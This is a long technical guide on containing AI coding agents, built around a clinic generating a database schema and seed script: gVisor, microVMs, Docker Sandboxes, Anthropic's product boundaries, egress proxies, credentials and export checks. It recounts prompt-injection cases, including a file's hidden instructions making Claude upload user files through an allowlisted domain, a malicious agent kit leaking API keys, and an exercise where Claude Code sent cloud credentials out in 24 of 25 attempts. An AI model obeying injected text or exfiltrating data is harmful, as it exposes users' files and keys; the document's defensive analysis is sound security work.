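gVisor also has gaps. It implements 274 of 350 Linux system calls, some of them only in part. Its developers list PostgreSQL 18.4 and MySQL 9.7.1 as compatible, on a best-effort basis, and running Docker inside gVisor as partly supported. gVisor's *Applications* advises that the only real way to find out whether a program works is to try it. That is easy here. Once the host has installed gVisor, the clinic's command needs one more option, `--runtime=runsc`.

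MicroVMs run a real Linux kernel, so programs seldom behave differently in them, but they can be hard to host and configure. Firecracker needs processor features that many rented cloud servers do not provide, because those servers are themselves virtual machines. Moore and Zenla say the alternative, renting a whole physical server from Amazon, costs more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual one. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* warns that one popular tool's default memory is so small that the system may kill programs, and that its microVMs start as root instead of the user set in the image. The clinic's PostgreSQL server would not start as root, so somebody would have to add a step to switch users.

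Sandbox products also vary in what they let an agent do. *SideKernel* (2026) tested this in five microVM sandboxes for Mac computers, using 23 tests. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the tests, so its own score deserves some caution, but the gap suggests that a sandbox can be secure and still interfere with ordinary work.

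Docker Sandboxes also solves the problem of the mounted socket by giving each microVM its own Docker service, so an agent can build and start containers without reaching the host's service. The agent can even run as root, because the hypervisor protects the host. By default, the usual start command still gives the agent read and write access to the current folder, and a program inside the sandbox can still put text on the host's clipboard, which a user might later paste into a terminal.

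### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company uses a different boundary for each of three products. The choice depends largely on whose files the agent needs and whether the user can judge what it is doing.

In the chat service claude.ai, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code has no access to the user's computer, but Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers whose code runs there remain exposed. A clinic that used this service would get `schema.sql` and `seed.py` as downloads.

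Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, with an operating-system sandbox for its shell commands. By default, these commands can read much of the disk and write inside the project folder, but they cannot use the network. The user can approve exceptions or add rules that restrict file access further. On Linux, as Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes, each shell command gets a fresh view of the file system, like a small container without an image. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (helper programs that give it extra abilities) run directly on the host. Magpie therefore blocks sensitive files twice, once for shell commands and once for the agent's own reading tool.

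The approval step also had flaws that let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder, according to reports Anthropic received. Each fix delayed reading the project's settings until the user had agreed.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so it uses a full virtual machine. The machine can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selects and a settings folder, and passwords and keys stay outside it. At first the agent loop also ran inside the machine, but this made the product unusable whenever the machine failed to start, so the engineers moved the loop out and left only the generated code inside. They also moved local MCP servers to the host, where they run with the same trust as any other program the user installs.

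The selected folder remains the most exposed. Anthropic offers read-only access, full access, and a mode that allows changes but no deletions. The third would prevent an agent from deleting the clinic's old `seed.py`, but not from replacing its contents. Companies also found that the virtual machine confining the agent hid its activity from their security software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but this does not replace live monitoring.

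Across the three products, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors proved dependable. The part that failed was a network proxy that Anthropic had written itself.

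## Network access and credentials for a working container

The clinic's container needs no proxy because its `docker run` command sets `--network none`. The job still works because the agent loop runs on the host and the image already contains Python, `psycopg` and PostgreSQL. Many set-ups need a network connection, however. An agent loop inside the container has to contact the model's provider at every step, and generated scripts often import packages that the image lacks. For example, the model might try to install Faker, a Python library that generates names and addresses, to give the 200 invented patients realistic names. Without a network connection, the installation would fail.

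### Removing the need for a network

The simplest way to avoid connecting the container to the model provider is to run the agent loop outside it, as OpenAI recommends. The host sends commands to the container and reads their output through the Docker service, so the container needs no network access.

The clinic could instead run a local model. Docker (2026) describes an experimental option, added in August, for running Claude Code in a sandbox with a model stored on the user's own machine. Unlike moving the loop, this also keeps the clinic's spreadsheet away from the provider. The local model would probably be weaker than the best hosted ones. If it runs as a separate program on the host, the container still needs a connection to that program.

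Developers can build the image with full network access and install packages before the model starts. The model then works with those packages. Developers have to guess what it will need, but the list for schema work is short: a database server, its client library, and perhaps a data generator such as Faker.

Keys that developers use during the build must not stay in the image. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis, who published 300 copies of a common image containing decoy keys. In the first batch of 100, the median time before somebody used an Amazon key was 51 seconds. Bots also emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, though they spent nothing from keys with restricted permissions. A private image is less exposed to strangers, but the model's code can still read everything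 in it.

If the model has to install packages while it works, the host can offer a fixed mirror, a server that holds copies of chosen packages at chosen versions. The clinic's container would then run something like this:

```bash
pip install --index-url https://packages.clinic.example/simple \
  --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

`--require-hashes` makes `pip` reject any file whose hash is not in `requirements.txt`, and `--only-binary` stops packages from running build code during installation. But generated code could run `pip` without these options or point it at another server. Only a network rule that blocks every other server can force installs to go through the mirror.

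The restriction is justified because a malicious package runs with the same access as the script that imports it. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an attack through JavaScript packages in which a script searched developers' machines for SSH keys (used for remote logins), cloud and GitHub tokens, and `.env` files, where many projects keep passwords. The attackers stored the stolen data in public repositories.

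A package name can be a security risk when a model chooses it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws in a helper function that installs packages in Amazon's agent sandboxes. A crafted name could run commands in the sandbox and obtain any temporary Amazon credentials the customer had attached. The flaws did not break the sandbox's Firecracker isolation. Amazon fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1 and advises customers not to pass model-generated package names to the helper. BeyondTrust, the security company that found the flaws, recommends attaching no credentials to code that doesn't need Amazon's services.

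### One request through a default-deny proxy

Suppose the clinic decided to run the agent loop inside the sandbox after all, using Docker Sandboxes. The loop would have to send its conversation with the model to `api.anthropic.com`. All its web traffic passes through a proxy on the host, which blocks every connection unless a rule allows it.

The domain name first has to become a numerical address. Programs that follow the sandbox's proxy settings normally leave this lookup to the proxy. Others use the sandbox's resolver, where Docker also applies the network policy. A lookup can reach a name server run by the domain's owner, and the name can carry data. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of the product's known flaws, includes one in which the resolver forwarded any name, so code could send data past the allowlist (the list of permitted destinations). The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0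 until 0.33.0, according to its official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026).

The proxy then compares the destination with its rules. Docker permits a TCP connection, the usual kind for web traffic, only if a rule matches. It disables UDP by default and blocks ICMP, two other protocols that could carry data out. NVIDIA describes a stricter system whose rules specify the program as well as the destination. This would be of limited help to the clinic because `pip` and `seed.py` run under the same Python interpreter, so a rule that lets one connect would probably let the other connect too.

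A destination rule permits every request to the allowed address. A request rule can be narrower, for instance by allowing only the path `/v1/messages`, where Anthropic's models receive their input. The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to read its path, so the sandbox must trust a certificate that the proxy supplies. Since version 0.53.0, Docker (2026) has ignored case when matching paths and queries, and it tells users to review any rule that depended on case.

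So far the request has no key. In a trace of the same product, DZone found no key in the sandbox and no authorisation header on the request when it left. The proxy on the host adds the header before it forwards the request:

```text
leaves the sandbox:  POST https://api.anthropic.com/v1/messages
                     (no key)

leaves the host:     POST https://api.anthropic.com/v1/messages
                     x-api-key: <the clinic's key>
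```

Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) shows the risk of putting a credential inside the sandbox. The company, which provides sandboxes for agents, used to pass the customer's credential to a process there. Its default set-up let any user in the sandbox take administrator rights without a password, so anyone who could run commands could read the credential from memory and impersonate the customer. Daytona fixed this on the day it received the report.

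The proxy should also remove any key that the sandbox supplies, as NVIDIA's does. stack.watch lists a flaw from October 2026 in which Docker's proxy could forward such a key along with its own. The service might then have accepted the request, and any data in it, under an attacker's account.

Finally, Docker (since version 0.37.0) logs the policy decision for each permitted connection, whether the connection succeeded, and how long it took. This gives the clinic a good record of where the loop connected, but not of what it sent.

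### Cowork's agent loop and the file-upload case

Anthropic at first ran Cowork's agent loop inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could let a command run outside it. This was a security advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive injected prompt, or a user tired of approving requests, can get that process to run a command without protection.

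Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host for reliability, so that it can still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails to start. The company says the change had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code the agent runs. The virtual machine also receives only a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. Anthropic's judgement seems reasonable, provided no input can make the loop run generated code on the host.

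The limits on network traffic had a gap, however. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to `api.anthropic.com` because the product could not work without them. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account through that domain. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy let the files through because the domain was on its allowlist.

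Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants every function available on it. It had allowed its own domain so that Claude could answer users, and the same rule permitted file uploads to any Anthropic account. Likewise, a rule that lets the clinic's container download code from GitHub may also let it upload patient records to a stranger's repository, unless a request rule blocks the upload. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese article, relays Docker's warning that default-deny with a long allowlist is closer to default-allow than it looks.

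To close the gap, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that reads requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Hostile code may be able to tamper with it more easily there than on the host. The proxy checks only requests to Anthropic's domain, so whoever adds another domain to the allowlist has to work out what a request there could do and whose account it could reach.

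### The Docker Sandboxes credential flaw

A proxy that keeps keys out of the sandbox can still send them to the wrong place. Peyton Kennedy, who discovered the flaw, reports in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that a malicious agent kit (a packaged configuration for an agent, often from a third party) could steal a developer's real API keys through Docker Sandboxes. The developer had to approve the kit once, and a later update could then expose the keys without a new approval request.

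The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0. PCQuest lists 13 services whose credentials were at risk, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub. A thief could use an AI key to run up charges and a GitHub token to read private source code, if the token's permissions allowed it. The demonstration used a test Anthropic key, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

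Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The proxy now sends a credential only to destinations that the developer has approved for it. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report, adds that the new version treats a stored approval with no destination as missing. Upgrading does not make a stolen key safe again, and the old logs are of limited help in detecting a theft. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) notes that they did not show that the proxy had added a key to a request. Developers who ran third-party kits on an affected version therefore have some reason to replace their keys even if nothing looks wrong.

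No code escaped from the microVM in this case, and no key had to enter it. stack.watch lists twelve other flaws in the product between June and mid-November 2026, four of which concern outgoing traffic or credentials. The rules for traffic and keys therefore seem to need at least as much testing as the virtual machine. The number of flaws does not necessarily mean that Docker's product is worse than its competitors, since more people may have examined it.

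### The clinic's network and credentials

The clinic can avoid most of this because its job needs no production credential. The test database runs in the container, so `DATABASE_URL` can hold a made-up password that works nowhere else. If the clinic uses a remote model, the loop on the host needs the provider's key, but the generated code does not.

The job doesn't need real patient records either. Before the host copies in the sample spreadsheet, someone at the clinic can replace its rows with invented ones that keep the same columns and awkward features, such as missing birth dates and double surnames. The model still gets the format it needs, and no real person's details go to the provider or anyone else.

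Credentials can still enter by accident. The clinic's command mounts only the input folder, but somebody might mount the whole project for convenience, including a `.env` file that contains the live `DATABASE_URL`. A read-only mount would not help, because the code could still read the file. Docker gives the same warning about its clone mode, in which the agent edits a private copy of a project but can still read the original folder. Docker also says that before version 0.37.1, an SSH session into a Docker sandbox passed in variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` by default.

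By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards requests from the sandbox to the user's SSH agent, a program on the host that holds private keys and signs logins with them. An attacker's code in the sandbox can't copy the keys, but it can use the agent to authenticate connections. The clinic's generated files require no remote logins, so the clinic should turn off this forwarding if it uses Docker Sandboxes.

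The container can keep `--network none` if the loop runs outside it and the packages are in the image. If the model needs Faker, the developers can add the package to the image and start again, which takes a few minutes. If they still choose to run the loop inside, the container needs access to one destination and one permitted path, with a proxy on the host adding the key. A low spending limit on that key would reduce the cost of a mistake in the proxy.

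Without `--network none`, Docker would give the container its ordinary connection, which normally permits outgoing traffic to the internet and often to other machines on the local network. An injected instruction in the spreadsheet could then exploit whatever the container held:

| What the container has | What an attacker could obtain with open egress |
|---|---|
| The brief and sample spreadsheet | The clinic's plans, and patients' details if the rows are real |
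| Drafts of `schema.sql` | The layout of the future database, which could help in a later attack |
| A provider's key, if the loop runs inside | Use of the model at the clinic's expense |
| A `.env` file mounted by mistake | The live database's password, and possibly its records at once |
| The network connection | A route to other machines at the clinic, and a way to download more hostile code |

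A closed network protects credentials better than the model's own caution. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer. Newer models may refuse more often, but the clinic doesn't need to rely on that.

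Even with the network off, data can leave the container in the text that the loop sends to the model and in the exported files. If the spreadsheet did contain real patient records, the model could copy them into `seed.py` as sample data, and the host would copy them out of the container when it exported that file.

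## Choosing and checking what leaves the container

Whether patient records in an exported `seed.py` spread further depends on which programs and people use the file. The same is true of anything else the model writes. Its work can reach everything the container permits while the model generates the files, plus everything each program or person has permission to reach when using them.

A consumer's authority sets the upper limit on what a file can do, but the file's actual effect depends on how the consumer handles its contents. A text editor running as administrator could delete every file on the machine, but it normally just displays `seed.py`, whereas the Python interpreter runs the lines as commands.

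### The clinic's files with three consumers

| Consumer | `schema.sql` | `seed.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Text viewer | Appears on the screen | Appears on the screen |
| Database account that owns one empty database | Can create, change or delete anything in that database | Has the same power over that database, plus the permissions of the Python process that runs it |
| Administrator's shell | Can change every database and run commands on the machine | Can read, change or contact whatever the machine can |

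Files opened in a text viewer can do almost nothing to the system. Their contents can still mislead a reader, and if somebody prints a file straight to a terminal, control characters in it can hide some of its lines. A viewer that shows control characters as symbols prevents this.

The restricted account works for `schema.sql` if only the database server interprets the file. Developers often run such files with `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client, which also interprets its own commands. A line that starts with `\!` makes `psql` run a shell command on the host with the permissions of whoever started `psql`, and the database account does not restrict it. The account also limits only what `seed.py` does to the database, not what its Python process does elsewhere.

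Running the schema and seed script from an administrator's shell gives them access to the whole machine and to every other system that passwords stored on it can open, even though the container is identical in all three cases.

The host can reduce the total by giving consumers less authority, for instance through database roles, or by accepting only files that can express less. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict standard. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects, and the agent's output should not create risks downstream. The clinic's model has read a spreadsheet that somebody else may have filled in, so the standard applies to both files it wrote. `seed.py` cannot meet it if the host runs the script with any useful authority.

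### Export formats ranked by power

The table lists five things the host could accept, from the least power for the model to the most.

| Export format | What the model decides | What a bad export could do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rows, such as CSV files | The values | Put false, private or misleading text in the tables |
| A schema in a restricted format | Tables, columns and rules from a fixed list | Produce a badly designed database |
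| SQL | Any statement | Whatever the database account may do, and more if the client has its own commands |
| A general program | Any instruction | Whatever the process that runs it may do |
| A whole workspace | Any number of files of any type | All of the above, plus whatever host tools do with files nobody requested |

Plain rows are the safest output, though not completely harmless. A spreadsheet program may treat a CSV cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula.

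In a restricted format, the model describes the schema as data and a fixed program on the host writes the SQL. The clinic's `appointments` table might look like this:

```json
{"table": "appointments",
 "columns": [
   {"name": "id",         "type": "integer", "primary_key": true},
   {"name": "doctor_id",  "type": "integer", "references": "doctors.id"},
   {"name": "patient_id", "type": "integer", "references": "patients.id"},
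   {"name": "starts_at",  "type": "timestamp"}
 ]}
```

The host's program accepts only a few types and allows only lower-case letters, digits and underscores in names. The format can't express "delete the patients table" or "run this command", so the host doesn't need to search for such commands. It also can't express useful features that its designers left out, such as a rule that an appointment must start during opening hours, until they add them.

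Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it less important to sandbox an agent's SQL queries than its Python code, because SQL is a specialised language and the database can enforce access rights on it. Their argument holds for SQL sent directly to the server, but not for a file that `psql` reads first.

*DA-Studio* (Liu, Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes a system that exports nearly everything. Its model analyses a user's data by writing Python, which runs in a Docker container with the session's folder mounted. The system records the folder's contents before and after each run, adds every new or changed file to an index, and lets the user download the collection as one archive. This makes sense for data analysis, where nobody knows in advance which charts and tables will be useful. But the clinic knows exactly which files it wants, and if it used the same rule, it would also receive every leftover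 draft and anything an injected instruction had caused the model to write.

### Exporting rows instead of the seed script

The clinic needs 1,208 rows, and the script is only a way to make them. The container can therefore run `seed.py` on its test database, and the host can take the rows and leave the script behind. In the command below, `$box` holds the container's ID, and `DATABASE_URL` holds the address of an empty test database inside it:

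```bash
docker exec "$box" sh -c '
  psql "$DATABASE_URL" -f /work/schema.sql &&
  python /work/seed.py &&
  for t in doctors patients appointments; do
    psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "\copy $t TO /work/$t.csv WITH (FORMAT csv, HEADER)"
  done'
```

This produces three CSV files totaling well under 100 kilobytes. The host creates the tables from a checked schema and loads the files with a fixed command. It never runs the model's Python code, so it doesn't need to install `psycopg` or give the script a password. The hidden line that acts when `DATABASE_URL` contains the live server's name also stays in the container and is deleted with it.

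The rows are still untrusted, because the model controlled the database they came from. But a malicious row can do far less harm than a malicious program, and PostgreSQL checks each value's type and each foreign key as it loads the rows.

This method has some drawbacks. The clinic can't later change a number to get 10,000 appointments unless it starts another container or has kept the script to run in one. Dates that were in the future at export eventually pass. For a test database with hundreds of millions of rows, the files would be too large to move easily, and a trusted generator on the host would work better.

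### An export procedure for the clinic

The host should request specific files by name and ignore everything else in the container. For the clinic, these are `schema.sql` and the three CSV files:

```bash
for f in schema.sql doctors.csv patients.csv appointments.csv; do
  docker exec "$box" sh -c "test -f /work/$f && ! test -L /work/$f" || exit 1
  docker exec "$box" head -c 1000001 "/work/$f" > "incoming/$f"
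  test "$(wc -c < "incoming/$f")" -le 1000000 || exit 1
done
```

The `test` line accepts ordinary files and rejects folders, devices and symbolic links (files that redirect a program to another path). The next line reads at most 1,000,001 bytes, so a huge file can't fill the host's disk, and the last line rejects anything over a million bytes.

Links are more dangerous when the host reads from a folder it shares with the container, because a link named `schema.sql` could point to a private file elsewhere on the host. Anthropic warns that a program must find out where a link leads before checking whether the path is permitted, since a link inside an approved folder can point outside it. The clinic's commands read files from inside the container, so even if generated code replaced a file with a link after the check, the link could lead only to something the container already had.

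The host then parses `schema.sql`, which means converting its text into a structure of statements and their parts. The program below uses `pglast`, a Python library based on PostgreSQL's own parser:

```python
from pglast import ast, parse_sql
from pglast.stream import RawStream

text = open("incoming/schema.sql", encoding="utf-8").read()
statements = parse_sql(text)            # stops if the text is not valid SQL

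for s in statements:
    if not isinstance(s.stmt, ast.CreateStmt):
        raise SystemExit("only CREATE TABLE is allowed")

with open("checked/schema.sql", "w", encoding="utf-8") as out:
    for s in statements:
        out.write(RawStream()(s.stmt) + ";\n")
```

The program accepts only statements on an approved list. A list of forbidden statements would be weaker, because its author would have to think of every dangerous one. The parser also distinguishes statements that look alike, so the program can accept a plain `CREATE TABLE` but reject `CREATE TABLE ... AS SELECT`, which copies existing data into a new table.

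Checking only the type of each statement is not quite enough, because a column's default value can include a function call, which the database runs whenever someone adds a row without giving that value. A fuller version would also check the functions, types and table names within each statement.

The program writes a new file from the parsed statements because two programs can interpret the same text differently. For instance, MySQL executes the contents of a comment that begins with `/*!`, while PostgreSQL's parser skips it. If the host checked the original file with PostgreSQL's parser and ran it in MySQL, a command in such a comment would pass the check and still run. The new file contains only what the parser recognised and leaves out comments, which could hold patient details or instructions to another model.

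The CSV files need a simpler check. The host confirms that each one has the expected columns and roughly the expected number of rows, and that every value has the right form.

Finally, the host records a hash of each checked file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Whoever runs the file can compute the hash again to confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was reviewed. This check doesn't catch errors that the reviewer missed.

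### A copy or a live shared folder

This procedure depends on files passing to the host at a definite moment, which some sandboxes don't have. In Docker Sandboxes' direct mount, the agent works in the user's own folder, and Docker notes that changes appear on the host as soon as the agent writes them. Host tools may then act on those files before anyone has reviewed them.

A shared folder also makes review less reliable, because an agent that is still working can change `schema.sql` after somebody has approved it. Hard links, which give one file several names, add another risk. If a file in the shared folder also has a name elsewhere on the host, the agent's edits will appear under that name too, and Docker's rules about permitted paths do not prevent this.

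In Docker's clone mode, the agent's edits stay in the sandbox until the user fetches them and chooses which ones to merge. A sandbox can also start without a shared project folder. The clinic's command is similar, since the only folder it shares is read-only.

A shared folder is convenient for a programmer who wants to watch the agent's changes in an editor. Docker recommends treating the results like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor, and Anthropic recommends reviewing every writable path after an unattended run. For the clinic, that could mean examining a whole project to get one schema and three tables of data.

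### Designs that narrow the output

Several published systems reduce how much of the final result the model writes. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) divides the work much as *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* does. Its system creates a fictional company, including internal databases, for testing AI agents. A person lists business questions, and a language model designs databases that could answer them. The model writes the schema, a plan for generating each column, and instructions for including rows that match each question. A validator checks the design and repairs clerical mistakes. The system returns a weak design to the model a limited number of times and keeps the best valid version.

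Ordinary code then generates every row from the plan. The results are repeatable, and changing the starting number changes the values but not the structure. Gruenbaum and colleagues do not describe a container for the model's work, but a design that doesn't run model-written programs has less need for one.

A plan also makes the data easier to check. After generation, the system compares each column with its declared categories, range and share of missing values. If the clinic's plan declared that appointments take place from Monday to Friday, this check would find the 281 weekend appointments that `seed.py` creates. Another check tests for relationships between columns by training a classifier to distinguish the generated rows from a copy with each column shuffled separately. If the classifier does no better than chance, the columns are unrelated. The clinic's data would fail if its plan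 assigned children to a paediatrician, because `seed.py` chooses every doctor at random.

Templates are another way to narrow the output. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) turns changes from public code projects into programming tasks, each needing its own Docker image. It starts from reviewed Dockerfile templates that already specify a small base image and an ordinary user. The model examines the project and uses a structured plan to fill in details such as software versions. If the build fails, the error goes back to the model, up to five times. On the same 2,377 Python changes, the system produced about 137% more usable tasks than an earlier method that extracts installation commands from a project's documentation. The methods probably differ in more than the templates, but at least the restriction did not prevent good results.

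However, the blanks also include installation commands, which can do almost anything the build permits. A single loosely restricted blank can undo the restrictions in the rest of the template. For example, a fixed version of `seed.py` would be safe to fill in if its only blanks were for the numbers of doctors and patients, but a blank for a Python expression would let the model insert any program.

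Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the model more freedom in *RepoClean*. They build test environments for 34 Python projects to measure how well agents remove obsolete code. One agent chooses a base image from a fixed catalogue. Another writes the complete Dockerfile and a test script, then calls a validation tool on the host. The tool checks the files' form, builds the image and runs up to ten of the project's test files. If the build or the tests fail, the agent can usually revise its files and retry, up to a total of ten attempts.

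The rules fix the Dockerfile's first line, which names the base image, but the agent writes the build instructions after it, so the host's Docker service runs the agent's commands before anyone reads them. Docker runs them in build containers, which is much safer than running them in an administrator's shell, but a build can normally use the network to download packages. The published settings limit each build to 40 minutes and list no network restriction. A successful build and passing tests show that the environment works, but the Dockerfile could still contain instructions that the environment doesn't need.

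OpenAI's *SchemaFlow* (2026) writes SQL for database changes but never runs it on a database, leaving that to somebody else. Its example request is to add a loyalty-level column to a shop's customer table and fill it from existing data. One agent converts the request into structured data, another lists what the change could affect, a third plans the rollout and how to undo it, and a fourth writes the SQL. The system saves everything in one file for review.

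This gives reviewers useful context, but the checks on the SQL are weak. They search the text for the expected table, columns and keywords, such as `CREATE INDEX`. OpenAI says this is "not a full SQL parser". The checks can detect a missing column but not an unwanted statement, so a draft that made the requested change and then deleted another table would pass. A column name that appeared only in a comment would also satisfy the search. The SQL is never run, even on a test database, so mistakes that would have caused an error remain in the draft.

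Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposes an algorithm called Commit Boundary that returns the result of generated code after several checks:

1. Parse the code, and reject it if the syntax is wrong.
2. Give it a risk score based on its use of system calls, files and the network.
3. If the score is high, block the code or ask a person to approve it.
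4. Run it in a Docker container with limits on time, memory and network access.
5. Check the output, and reject anything that fails.
6. Record the code, result and risk score in a log, then return the result.

The checks and the container together add 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when a new container has to start. The container takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of that. If one is already waiting, it takes only about 0.05 seconds. The clinic would hardly notice the delay in a job that lasts several minutes.

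Commit Boundary fits the plan to export rows instead of `seed.py`, because the host receives output and doesn't have to run the code. The human approval seems misplaced for the clinic, though, because it comes before the code runs in the container, where a mistake can do little damage. Reviewing the output would be a better use of a person's time, since the algorithm checks it only automatically. The risk score would also help little, because even an ordinary seed script reads environment variables and opens a database connection.

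Maloyan tested Commit Boundary as part of a larger set of defences. Across 847 attack scenarios, the set reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. The results do not show how much of that reduction came from Commit Boundary, and nobody had used the set in production.

### What valid files can still get wrong

Even if the clinic's schema contains only permitted statements and every row loads without an error, the database can still have the wrong rules. For example, the `appointments` table allows Doctor 3 to have two patients at ten o'clock on the same morning. The test data does not reveal this because `seed.py` gives every appointment in the clinic a different start time. The rows would load with or without a rule against double bookings, so the clinic might not discover that the rule is missing until two patients arrived to see the same doctor at the same time.

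*How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often models miss such relationships. The study tested six models using 902 schemas. When the models designed databases from human-written requirements, none scored above 0.27 for foreign keys, where 1 means a perfect match with the reference design.

The score probably makes the designs look worse than they were. A foreign key counts as correct only if its tables and columns have the same names as in the reference, apart from small differences in spelling style, so a sensible alternative design can lose points. Incomplete requirements also cause much of the difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini's score on one group rose from 0.228 to 0.909 when it worked from complete descriptions that a model had written from the finished schemas. The clinic can therefore put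 its rules in the brief, including the obvious ones. The study did not score default values, checks on individual columns or the data itself.

*On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in two models tested with three prompting methods. The models missed important entities and relationships, represented constraints inconsistently and did not cover all the requirements. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect designer can't know about a rule that isn't written down.

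A valid row can also create a security problem. If the clinic later asks for staff logins, the model might add a `users` table and an administrator account with a simple password, as many tutorials do. The row would satisfy every constraint, and tests that log in with it would pass. But if somebody loads the row into the live system, anyone who guesses the password could use the account. The host should reject rows for login tables and create those accounts itself.

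Tests are especially likely to miss excessive permissions, because extra permissions rarely make a test fail. A line such as `GRANT ALL ON patients TO PUBLIC` lets every account on the database read and change the patients table, but the application still works normally. The clinic's export program rejects this line because it isn't a `CREATE TABLE` statement. A program that accepted all valid SQL would let it through.

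A database cannot distinguish real personal data from invented data. If the sample spreadsheet contains real patient data, the host can search the exported files for every name and birth date in it. This finds direct copies but can miss a name with one letter changed. Starting with a spreadsheet of invented data is more reliable.

Some harmful text has no effect until another model reads it. Suppose the clinic later adds an assistant that answers staff questions from the database. An instruction injected into the original spreadsheet could have led the first model to put a similar instruction in a patient's name, which PostgreSQL would store as ordinary text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend treating a database as untrusted if other people can change its data. In one of their designs for an agent that answers questions from databases, generated code processes the query results and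 no language model reads them. This prevents text in the database from steering a model, but the agent can no longer examine the results to decide whether it needs another query.

The clinic can also make such text harder to include. Its test patients don't need realistic free text, so the host can require every name to match a pattern such as "Patient 17". If realistic names matter, the host can at least limit their length and the characters they contain. Anthropic points out a related danger in systems with several agents, where one agent may trust another's output more than outside material because it came from the same system. An exported schema deserves no extra trust for coming from the clinic's own system, because the model that wrote it had read the spreadsheet.

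### How much human review can help

Unlike a parser, a person can notice that a rule against double bookings is missing. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and reports that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

The 93% figure is limited evidence about exported files because it covers approvals of individual actions while the agent works, and reading a finished schema is a different task. Anthropic also does not say how many of the approved actions were harmful. Most requests in ordinary programming are presumably reasonable, so even a careful user might approve 93% of them. The figure is consistent with inattention but doesn't show how common inattention is.

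Reducing the number of approvals seems sensible. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let its agent work freely within set boundaries, permission prompts fell by 84%. The clinic can go further by requiring no approvals while the model works in its closed container, then reviewing the export once.

That review can be short because the checked schema contains three `CREATE TABLE` statements and the reviewer needs only a few sample rows from each table. Some of the most useful questions require no knowledge of SQL. The host could ask the clinic's manager whether a doctor can see two patients at once, whether the clinic opens on Saturdays, and what should happen to the record when a patient cancels.

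## Running the schema and seed script on a database

Once the host loads `schema.sql` and the three CSV files, the original container no longer limits what they can do. Loading them from a second hardened container would help only in part, because a program such as `psql` sends its SQL to the database server, which runs the statements in its own process. The container can keep `psql` away from the host's files, but if a `DELETE` reaches the live server under an account with the right to delete, the server will still delete the rows. `seed.py` needs limits on its access to both the host and the database, so if the clinic decides to run the script after all, the safest place is a new container whose only network route is to a test database.

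### Roles and ownership

PostgreSQL accounts are called roles, and a role that can log in is much the same as a user. The role that creates a table normally owns it. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner and superusers can do anything with a new table until other roles are granted rights such as `SELECT` to read rows or `INSERT` to add them. The right to alter or drop the table comes with ownership and can't be granted or revoked separately, as explained in Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the version 17 manual.

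The clinic can therefore use two roles. One creates and owns the three tables. The reception software logs in as the other, which can read, add and change rows. A faulty seed script run with the software's password could still overwrite every patient's name, but `DROP TABLE patients` would fail. Two roles help less with migrations, because PostgreSQL has no separate privilege for adding a column. Adding one requires the owner's rights, which also allow dropping the table.

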